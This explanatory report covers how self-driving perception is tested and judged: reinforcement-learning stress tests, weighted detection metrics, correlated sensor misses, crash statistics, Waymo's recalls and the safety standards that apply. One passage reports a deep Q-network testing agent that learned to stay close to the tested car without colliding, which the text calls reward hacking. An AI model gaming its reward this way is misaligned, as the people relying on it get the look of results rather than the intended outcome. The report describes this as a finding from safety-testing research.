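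The safest response depends on whether a person or the car is driving. A driver assistance system can warn the driver and slow down. A driverless car has to slow to a speed that suits the remaining range of its sensors, or leave the traffic lane and stop, because dense fog may put it outside its operational design domain. Stopping in the lane is dangerous because the drivers behind also have poor visibility. According to 试驾备忘录, Tesla's FSD V15, released in November 2026, adjusts its speed control in bad weather.

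A driving policy could learn this caution through reinforcement learning, but only if its training includes obscured sensors. RAD's training scenes, for example, were selected for dense traffic and collision risk, not for weather. A policy trained only on clear images has never been penalised for driving as if the road is clear when the detector lists no objects. Adding fog to the rendered images would give it that experience, as long as the simulated fog hides as much as real fog does.

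## Using reinforcement learning to search for perception failures

Engineers would rather find such failures in simulation than on the road, but dangerous moments are also rare in realistic simulated traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues simulated a self-driving car on a two-lane highway among vehicles that behaved like real drivers. The car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives of 400 m. Estimating a crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, takes about 30 crashes, or about 190 million drives at this rate. Reinforcement learning can shorten the search by training an agent to cause failures.

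### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing treats the search as a Markov decision process in which the agent controls the environment instead of the car. At each time step, the agent picks a disturbance, such as sensor noise or a change in a pedestrian's speed, and the simulator computes the driving system's response. Researchers developed the method for aircraft collision avoidance, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to a car with noisy sensors approaching a crosswalk.

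A reward for failures alone would favour absurd disturbances, such as deleting the whole lidar scan. The reward therefore also depends on how likely each disturbance is:

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system has failed} \\ \log p(a) & \text{if the run continues} \\ -\alpha & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \end{cases}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability of disturbance $a$ under a model of the environment, and $\alpha$ is a large penalty. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the disturbances are independent, the agent with the highest total reward has found the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure.

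For example, suppose each lidar point on a vehicle has a 10% chance of disappearing. Removing a point instead of leaving it lowers the agent's reward by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A failure that requires 15 missing points therefore lowers the reward by 33 compared with an undisturbed run, and one that requires 112 lowers it by 246. Training steers the agent toward the failure with 15 missing points, provided $\alpha$ is well above 33. Otherwise the agent could get a higher reward by removing no points.

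### Simulated rain on a lidar system

In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) used this method to test a perception system with three parts: the lidar detector PointPillars, a tracker with a Kalman filter, and CoverNet, a network that predicts where each vehicle will go. They tested it on 123 nuScenes scenes recorded in clear weather.

A program based on the physics of light scattering added rain to the scans. It removed some points, shifted others and created false returns from raindrops. The agent chose a rain rate and a random seed. The seed is a number that determines which points change, so engineers can replay any failure exactly. Tracking failed if the system lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 m. Prediction failed if CoverNet's five most confident paths all ended more than 15 m from the vehicle's true position. Errors that also occurred without rain did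 not count.

The agent used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of disturbances and devotes more attempts to those that start well. It ran up to 2,000 attempts per scene. This method is reinforcement learning without a deep network, and the search starts over in every scene.

Delecki and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with random search, given the same number of attempts, and with an attack called ISO. ISO uses the detector's internal features to find and delete the points that matter most for recognising a vehicle.

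| Search | Rain (mm/h) | Scenes with a failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| ISO | – | 69.1% |
| Random | 20–40 | 25.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 20–40 | 51.2% |
| Random | 5–15 | 22.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 5–15 | 31.7% |
| Random, prediction failures only | 5–15 | 21.9% |
| Adaptive stress testing, prediction failures only | 5–15 | 29.3% |

In heavy rain, the agent found failures in twice as many scenes as random search. In lighter rain, it found them in only about 12 more scenes. ISO found the most perception failures, but real rain doesn't selectively affect the points a detector relies on. ISO found no prediction failures because it usually stopped the detector from finding the vehicle at all, and CoverNet can't predict a path for a vehicle that has no track.

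The agent often found subtler failures. In a simpler test without the rain model, it removed 15 points from the front of a turning car in a single scan. The detector's estimate of the car's heading then flipped by almost 180°, and CoverNet predicted that the car would drive the opposite way. ISO removed 112 points from the same car. In one of the rain scenes, a car beside the self-driving car accelerated straight ahead, but the disturbed detections made it appear to be cutting in, which could cause phantom braking.

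These tests replayed recordings, so they can show perception errors but not whether the car would have crashed. A 2 m error in locating another vehicle counts as a failure even if that vehicle is nowhere near the car's path. The search took 90 minutes per scene on a desktop computer, or about 185 hours for all 123 scenes.

### Training traffic on the dangerous moments

Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to make the car crash, instead of disturbing the sensor data. When they used ordinary deep reinforcement learning, the network learned nothing, because crashes were so rare that the few useful examples were lost among millions of uneventful moments.

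Dense reinforcement learning trains only on critical states, in which the other vehicles' next moves can change the risk of a crash. In other states, the policy gradient is zero on average and adds only noise, so removing them leaves the average gradient unchanged and greatly reduces the noise. In the crash-seeking experiment, the method discarded 99.3% of time steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes, including one in which three vehicles boxed in the self-driving car.

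However, researchers cannot measure safety with traffic that simply causes as many crashes as possible. In the main experiments, the other vehicles drove normally almost all the time. At critical moments, the network set the probability that one of them would make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. In this traffic, the car crashed in 0.32% of drives, about 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic.

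Importance weights correct for this. If $P(x)$ is the probability of a drive $x$ in normal traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the trained traffic, the crash rate is

$$\hat{P}(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}_{\text{crash}}(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{\text{crash}}$ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose real drivers would cut in at a certain moment with a probability of 0.0001, and the trained vehicle does so with a probability of 0.1. A crash after that move counts as 0.001 of a crash. If 1,000 drives produce three crashes with an average weight of 0.00005, the raw rate is 0.3% but the estimated rate is 0.000015%, or about one in 6.7 million.

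The reward is calculated from the same weights. Each crash brings a penalty that grows with its weight, and the network receives no bonus for it. The network therefore learns to cause the crashes that are most likely in normal traffic more often, which makes the estimate more precise.

The weighted rates matched those from normal traffic, both overall and for each type of crash. Reaching the same precision took 91,000 drives instead of 190 million, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. On two test tracks, where a real car drove among simulated vehicles, it took 156 and 117 tests instead of more than 20 million, a speed-up of about 100,000 times. The track figures depend on simplified models of human drivers. With the full models, the team would have needed around 10,000 laps.

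The estimate is unbiased only if the trained traffic can produce every crash that normal traffic can. If $q(x)$ is zero for some type of crash, weighting cannot correct for its absence. When Feng and colleagues used the network being trained to collect its own training data, it missed some crashes and the estimated rate was too low. They fixed this by collecting the data with a separate policy that never changed.

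These experiments test driving decisions much more than detection. On the tracks, the car received the simulated vehicles' positions by radio, so a detector that missed every truck would not have affected the result. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) simulates perception errors by corrupting the positions that the driving policy receives. This shows how a perception error leads to a crash, but not which images or lidar scans would cause the error.

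### Searches that include rendered sensor data

Testing the detector itself requires sensor data, which takes a lot of computation to generate. Feng and colleagues used 60,000 time steps in each round of training. For a car with six cameras, that would mean 360,000 images per round.

One solution is to train the traffic first and render it afterwards. *TeraSim-World* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which shares researchers with the *Nature* paper, uses dense reinforcement learning to control how often dangerous events occur. An NVIDIA video model then turns the resulting traffic into six-camera video. The search targets dangerous traffic, so any difficulty for the detector is incidental.

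Most other recent work with rendered data replaces reinforcement learning with a search that needs less computation. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) argues that learned adversaries are often limited to the scenes they were trained on. Its method runs each scene twice. After the first run, a prediction model proposes 32 paths for another vehicle, and the program picks the one that best combines an early collision, realistic behaviour and smooth motion. In the second run, the vehicle follows that path while the driving model receives generated camera images. The scores of two end-to-end driving models, UniAD and VAD, dropped sharply.

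*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) saves computation by searching for failures in a smaller copy of the driving model and rendering only the scenes that the search selects. Scenes that make the copy fail do not always make the original model fail.

*PerturbationDrive* (2026) is closer to a perception test because it alters the camera frames before a driver assistance system receives them. It increases the disturbance until the system fails, and it can also search over disturbances and road layouts together.

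Industry practitioners involved in the review *From Research to Practice* (2026) found tests that combine adversarial traffic with generated images complex, and wanted lidar data as well. According to *DecoupleGS* (2026), existing sensor simulators have to give up some realism to run faster or to include traffic that reacts to the car.

### Repeated failures and misleading rewards

Once an agent has found one failure that earns a high reward, it gains little by looking for other kinds. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, searched for 25 failures at a crosswalk with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped, and the car could not have prevented the failure.

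They then added a reward for failures in which the road users' paths differed from those in earlier failures. With the same number of attempts, the agent found 15 failures of the kind already found, four in which a car braked too little for a pedestrian, and six in which one car came too close to the other. In a separate experiment, a crash counted only if the car had broken a set of safe-driving rules. The agent found a case in which a car failed to stop for a pedestrian because of sensor noise.

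Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, found up to 83% more distinct failures of a simulated self-driving car when their evolutionary search aimed for variety as well as failure. But failures in which the car takes different paths may still have the same cause, and a detector that misses a white truck may produce the same path, straight ahead without braking, as one that misses a cyclist in the dark. A search for distinct perception failures would therefore have to compare what the detector missed.

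*RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) excludes unavoidable crashes by keeping a scene only if the recorded drive would end in a collision and the program can find a manoeuvre that avoids it. It found at least one such scene for 119 of 150 nuScenes recordings, with an average computing time of 112 seconds each.

*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated an experiment in which reinforcement learning had clearly beaten random testing of a camera-lidar driving model. The original experiment had detected collisions differently for the two methods. With the same collision detection for both, they found almost the same number of violations on a straight road, 6.15 and 6.20 per four-hour run.

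Giamattei and colleagues then tried a deep Q-network that controlled the vehicle ahead, the weather and a pedestrian. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on two routes, but fewer on the third. The agent earned a small reward at every step for being close to the tested car and a very large one for a collision. On the third route it learned to stay close without colliding, which is reward hacking. On every route, most of the collisions happened because the driving model could not avoid a stopped vehicle that partly blocked its lane.

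### Errors in the simulator and failures it cannot produce

A search that maximises failures will also find the simulator's mistakes, because a badly drawn pedestrian can easily make a detector fail. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) moved vehicles within scenes rebuilt from real drives, and some vehicles looked malformed when the new view showed a side that the cameras had barely recorded. They repaired the images with another network, checked that a detector could still find the moved vehicle, and removed the remaining bad scenes by hand.

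This check is suited to training planners. After fine-tuning on the scenes, the planner SparseDrive collided in 28.2% of runs on a separate benchmark, down from 52.7%, although UniAD improved only slightly. In a search for perception failures, the check would be counterproductive because it discards real misses along with rendering errors. Engineers would instead have to confirm each failure on real data, for instance by recreating it on a test track.

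Failures that the simulator cannot produce are harder to notice. Delecki and colleagues simulated rain that changes the lidar points but not the traffic, so their search could not find a failure caused by a truck's spray or a pedestrian under an umbrella. Feng and colleagues did not simulate weather.

### Why a list of failures is not a failure rate

A thorough search can find even very unlikely failures. Suppose rain causes a tracking failure in one of every 1,000 random attempts at a scene. With 2,000 attempts, even random search has an 86% chance of finding one. The 31.7% in Delecki and colleagues' results is therefore the share of scenes in which the agent found a failure, not the share in which rain would cause one. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the system is safe either, since it may have stopped too early or looked in the wrong places.

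Importance weights could turn such a list of failures into a failure rate, but calculating them requires the natural probability of every disturbance. Feng and colleagues could estimate this probability for traffic from large recordings of human driving, and they suggest collecting similar data for weather. Nobody has comparable data for a sofa on the road or mud on one camera. The rain model gives the probability of a particular pattern of lost points at a given rain rate, but not how often it rains that hard where the car drives.

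## From detection errors to the reliability of the vehicle

Average precision (AP) counts objects, whereas a crash rate counts events per mile, so AP is not a failure rate. In a test set with equal numbers of cars and pedestrians, missing a parked car across the street lowers mean AP about as much as missing a child in the self-driving car's lane.

A crash rate depends on three other quantities:

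$$\text{crashes per mile} = \lambda\, m\, c$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of encounters per mile in which the car must respond to an object, $m$ is the probability that it fails to detect the object in time, and $c$ is the probability that such a failure ends in a collision. If the car has one such encounter every ten miles and one failure in ten ends in a collision, $m$ must be 1 in 10,000 for the car to average one crash per million miles.

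The miss rate on a benchmark is a poor substitute for $m$. In the nuScenes tests of Cao and colleagues, the camera and lidar detectors both missed 5.2% of the objects within 10 m. With the same $\lambda$ and $c$, an $m$ of 5.2% would mean a crash about every 1,900 miles. Driverless cars crash far less often than that, partly because they have many frames in which to detect an object and partly because most objects in a benchmark never get in the car's way.

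### Weighting errors by their effect on the drive

One remedy is to give each object a weight. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, the 2022 work on detection thresholds, bases the weight on the object's distance, orientation and speed relative to the car. In simplified form, the weighted recall is

$$R_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of object $i$, and $d_i$ is 1 if the detector found it and 0 if not. In a scene with a child ahead (weight 1) and nine parked cars (weight 0.05 each), missing one parked car gives a weighted recall of 1.40/1.45, or 0.97. Missing the child gives 0.45/1.45, or 0.31. Ordinary recall over all ten objects is 0.9 in both cases. When the paper compared nine detectors on nuScenes, the leaders of the ordinary ranking were, in several settings, not the best by the weighted measures.

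Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, let a planner decide what matters. They run the same planner twice, once with the labelled objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how far apart its two predictions of the car's future position $x_t$ are:

$$\text{PKL} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_t \mid \text{labels})\,\|\,p(x_t \mid \text{detections})\big)$$

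$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. A planner that can only brake or continue might brake with a probability of 0.9 when the child is on its list and 0.05 when the child is missing. The divergence is then 0.9 log(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.95), or about 2.4. If a missing parked car changes the probability of braking from 0.02 to 0.015, the divergence is less than 0.001.

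The score depends on the quality of the planner. If the planner never learned to avoid a fallen ladder, a detector that misses the ladder receives no penalty. An error can also go unpenalized by chance, as when the detector misses a child but the planner is already stopping for a red light. Like AP, the score is an average over recorded scenes, whose mix may differ from what the car encounters on the road.

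### When errors share a cause

At ten frames a second, a detector gets ten chances in one second to find a pedestrian. If it misses 1% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of missing all ten is

$$0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$$

If the cause of a miss instead persists through the whole second, such as a dark coat against a dark wall, the detector misses the same 1% of pedestrians in every frame, and the probability of missing a pedestrian for the whole second is 0.01. The per-frame recall is 99% in both cases, so testing on separate frames cannot distinguish them.

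Real detectors have both kinds of miss, but the persistent kind soon accounts for most of the pedestrians who remain undetected. Even if only a tenth of the missed frames have a persistent cause, the probability of missing a pedestrian for the full second is about 1 in 1,000. Engineers therefore need to measure misses per encounter, for instance as the share of pedestrians who stay undetected for a second or more.

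The same reasoning applies to sensors. If a camera and a lidar each miss one object in 1,000, and their misses are independent, they jointly miss one in a million. Now let a shared cause, such as dense smoke, hide one object in 10,000 from both. The joint miss rate is then

$$10^{-4} + (9 \times 10^{-4})^2 \approx 1.01 \times 10^{-4}$$

which is about 100 times higher than with independent misses. The shared cause sets a floor. A third sensor that the same smoke also blinds would leave the rate at about 1 in 10,000, and so would halving each sensor's separate errors.

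With equal miss rates $p$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the misses, the joint rate is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

At a $p$ of 1 in 1,000, a correlation of just 0.1 produces the same floor. The miss rates that Cao and colleagues measured for cameras and lidar imply a correlation of about 0.4. It could be lower for a pair of detectors that miss less often, but it is not safe to assume that it is zero. The shared cause also need not be physical, since two networks can learn from the same incomplete labels or pass their features through the same fusion layers.

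Cars in a fleet also share causes of failure, because they all run the same software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes an example from Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt in either collision. Waymo called such encounters exceptionally rare, which was probably true, but the two collisions were not independent, because both cars were running the same software on the same road.

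### How many miles are enough

The most direct evidence of reliability is a record of driving without crashes. If crashes occur independently at a rate of $p$ per mile, the probability of having none in $n$ miles is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting $e^{-pn} = 0.05$ gives $pn = \log 20 \approx 3.0$, and therefore

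$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also applies to detection. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails to detect fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in time, engineers need 30,000 encounters without a failure. A lidar with ten scans a second collects 30,000 scans in 50 minutes, but these show the same few people repeatedly, so they are not 30,000 independent encounters.

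Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, applied the rule to deaths in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would need

$$\frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death to show that its rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Measuring the rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

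Commercial fleets collect miles faster than that. In its file on Waymo's school bus incidents, NHTSA reported that the company's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. At this pace, 275 million miles take 2.6 years. The total would have reached about 240 million by the end of November 2026, and probably more, since the fleet has grown. Even if nobody had died in those 240 million miles, the upper bound would be 1.25 deaths per 100 million, slightly above the human rate in RAND's calculation.

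The rule also assumes that the driver stays the same, but software updates change the driver. One of Waymo's releases, dated August 20, 2025, made its cars drive past stopped school buses. The 100 million miles before it provided no evidence about this fault, because the earlier software didn't have it. Most of the code and training data carry over between releases, so treating every release as a new driver would be too strict. Engineers have to judge how much of the old evidence still applies, because this can't be calculated from the mileage.

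### What the crash data show

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they allow a comparison sooner. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities. They limited the human data to the kinds of road Waymo's cars used and adjusted for where in each city those cars drove. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo has since raised its claim to 95% fewer serious crashes.

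Differences this large are hard to explain away, but the exact percentages are uncertain because serious crashes are few. If human drivers would have had 13 serious crashes over the same distance and the fleet had 2, the reduction would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 98%. The interval would be wider still if some crashes shared a cause, as the two collisions with the towed pickup did.

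Another objection is that the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so it is easier to beat than a sober driver in a new car. Defenders reply that this average is what a robotaxi replaces. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different things, and the data only include the comparison with the average.

The 56.7 million miles were driven on city streets, mostly in mild weather areas, so they provide little evidence about motorways or snow. Waymo supplied the mileage and its employees did the analysis, although outsiders can check the crash counts against the reports that companies must send to NHTSA. The results also reflect the whole service, including remote staff who help the cars and managers who suspend service in bad conditions. They are evidence about the detector only in that its errors rarely led to injuries with all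 the other safeguards in place.

Crash data also omit dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash, such as driving past a school bus while children are getting off. The recall filings are a better source for this behaviour.

### Waymo's recalls

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA. For driverless cars, the remedy is usually a software update, which the company has often completed before it files the report. The reports include the company's own description of the defect, so readers can ask whether the car failed to detect something, interpret it, or act on it.

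| Filed | Vehicles | Problem | What failed |
|---|---:|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Pickup towed at an angle | Interpretation |
| June 2024 | 672 | Utility pole | Interpretation |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Gates and chains | Detection or action |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped school buses | Interpretation |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded roads | Action |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zones | Recognition, action or both |
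| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes | Not shown |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Police hand signals | Probably interpretation |

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), four conditions had to coincide: the pole stood within the road with no hard road edge around it on the map, the perception system gave it a low "damage score", it was in the car's intended path, and there were no other objects nearby that the car would have avoided. An object must be detected before it can be scored, so the car had detected the pole but misjudged it. Waymo corrected both the software and the map.

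Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. NHTSA had cited seven of them, and Waymo told the agency about the other nine. The report attributes the collisions to how the car detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection" (ADS means automated driving system), but doesn't give the number for each cause. A car could plausibly miss a chain, which returns few laser points, but the record doesn't establish that this happened.

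Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a failure that followed successful detection. On faster roads, a car could detect a lane that might be too flooded to drive through and "slow but not stop".

### School buses, before and after the fix

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, it described a driverless Waymo car that stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it. The car passed close to children getting off on one side of the bus and the stop arm on the other. It had plainly detected the bus, because it steered to avoid the corner.

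Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how such an error could arise. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The August 20 release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software could then classify a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and the car would drive on to clear the path. The feature became a hazard only after the change to prediction, so a detector with a perfect AP would not have prevented the error.

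Waymo identified the first such event on September 22 and installed the fix between November 5 and 17. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. It announced the recall on December 5 (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025) and filed it on December 10.

The violations continued after the fix. The NTSB is investigating incidents with school buses in Austin, Texas, on January 12 and 14, 2026, about two months later. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a remedy worked, and announced it on November 9. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The agency keeps the total confidential, so the exact share is unknown. Waymo says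 it has had no citations since March.

The query covers 2,895 vehicles and the recall covered 3,067. The two populations are about a year apart, and cars that have since left the fleet could account for the difference. The sources also conflict on when the 19 violations documented by Austin's school district happened. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) places all 19 after the update, which is very unlikely. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, cited the 19 in a message asking whether Waymo had a fix and planned a recall, so they all happened before the filing of December 10. The 12 citations in the filing all date from before the fix was complete.

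The causes of the later incidents are not public. Wilson reports that in at least one case a remote operator in Michigan misidentified a school bus, which would make that a human error. NHTSA's query is meant to establish the causes, and opening it does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed.

### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo recalled its freeway software twice in 2026. The first followed six events in Phoenix in April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18 alone, in which cars drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the events to cars wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". For Phoenix, the filing states that the cars did not recognise the closures,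 but not whether the detector missed the signs or the software ignored signs it had detected. For the Bay Area, it doesn't specify whether the cars failed to recognise the closures at all.

One cause can also produce many events, as with the seven cars in one day. Counting them as seven independent failures would overstate how much evidence they provide about the general failure rate.

Waymo suspended freeway driving, began installing new software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25. Documents give different dates for this recall because Waymo decided on it on June 8 and, according to an NHTSA acknowledgement letter, reported it on June 12. The first version of Waymo's filing is dated June 17 and lists no finished remedy. An amended version followed on July 2.

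The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, and it reduced speed where it suspected one. But Waymo's cars were in eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Rivers also describes a car that drove onto the shoulder and tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

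Waymo filed the second freeway recall on Thursday, November 19, together with the one on hand signals, and announced both the next day. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem. No collision or injury resulted from those events. Waymo's public description says that a car may enter a closed lane under unusual circumstances and keep driving in it. It does not say whether the car failed to detect the cones, misinterpreted them, or recognized them and drove past anyway.

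The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, cites a report that the November recalls cover 3,871 vehicles, but this is the June figure, which counted only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway trips. Rivers, who cites the new recall documents, gives 4,488 vehicles of the fifth and sixth generations, and *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) gives the same number. The higher figure is therefore correct. The 3,791 vehicles in the flood recall are a separate count, not a misprint of 3,871.

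The hand-signal recall followed a collision at an intersection. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would know that an order to stop still holds when a truck passes between them and the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped, which suggests that the car had detected and interpreted the signal correctly but did not retain it, though the published accounts are too short to confirm this. Waymo had completed the update by November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

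### How much better detection would help

The record does not show that a missed object was the only cause of any of the eight recalls. In the clearest cases, the car had detected the pole, the bus or the water, and the error came later. Raising the detector's AP would not have fixed these faults.

This doesn't show that detection is solved. Waymo's cars carry lidar, radar and cameras, and their results do not extend to cars with fewer sensors, such as the Teslas that failed to detect or keep tracking vehicles ahead in poor visibility. Recalls also over-represent faults that repeat in a recognisable pattern. Missing one unusual object in an unusual place is unlikely to lead to a recall, but many such misses can add up to a large share of the risk.

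Some crashes fit none of the three categories. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, the child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. A detector cannot find a child who is hidden from every sensor, so the car can only drive slowly enough near schools and parked cars to stop once the child appears. That is a decision about speed.

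### What the standards ask of perception

The older safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a failed chip or a software bug. A detector that misses a stroller has not malfunctioned in this sense, because it is still correctly computing the output its weights determine. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such failures under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Under this standard, developers should look for performance limits and the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun or an unusual trailer. Scenarios are classified as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. Developers should reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown hazardous ones until they can argue that few remain. The accelerated searches in the previous section are a way to find these unknown scenarios.

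Under ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), developers of machine learning systems should derive requirements for the network from the safety of the whole vehicle, show that the training and test data cover the intended operating conditions, and keep monitoring the network after release. For a pedestrian detector, a requirement could limit how many pedestrians within stopping distance stay undetected for half a second, with separate tests for children, darkness and rain, because a target for average precision (AP) would not be enough.

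UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. A developer who claims that two sensors jointly miss one object in a million would have to justify the assumption that their errors are independent. The standard also calls for indicators that show in daily operation whether the assumptions still hold. If joint misses turn out to be 100 times as common as assumed, the developer has to revise the argument even if nobody has been hurt.

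None of the three sets a minimum AP or a maximum miss rate. A universal figure would make little sense, because the acceptable miss rate depends on the car's speed, its sensors and where it drives. Critics can still fairly object that without one, the developer has to set the hardest number.

### US and UN rules in late 2026

In the United States these standards are voluntary, and no federal rule tests how well an automated driving system detects objects. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to the federal standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and lights. The closest thing to a perception test is a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, which will require new cars to brake for vehicles and pedestrian dummies on a test track. The rule sets a minimum requirement for ordinary cars and doesn't cover closed lanes, school buses or hand signals.

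Federal oversight of driverless cars therefore works mainly after the fact. Companies must report certain crashes, as Waymo did within five days of the one in Santa Monica, and NHTSA can investigate and press for a recall. States control permits, and California's DMV took only days to end Waymo's freeway trips there. The school bus case shows the weakness of this approach, since NHTSA opened its review of the remedy almost a year after Waymo had declared it complete.

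Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, including the members of the European Union and Japan, require approval before sale. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver may stop supervising. It requires a system limited to 60 km/h to detect at least 46 m ahead, which is about the distance in which a car at that speed can stop if it brakes at 3.7 m/s² after half a second. The regulation originally covered speeds only up to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h, with a longer detection range required at higher speeds.

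A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving systems in general. The responsible working party approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. UN regulations enter into force at least six months after adoption, so this one could not have taken effect by early December. The draft combines a safety case with an audit of the developer's safety management, tests on tracks and roads, and reports from vehicles in service. It resembles UL 4600 more than Regulation 157 and leaves the developer to show how good the car's perception needs to be.
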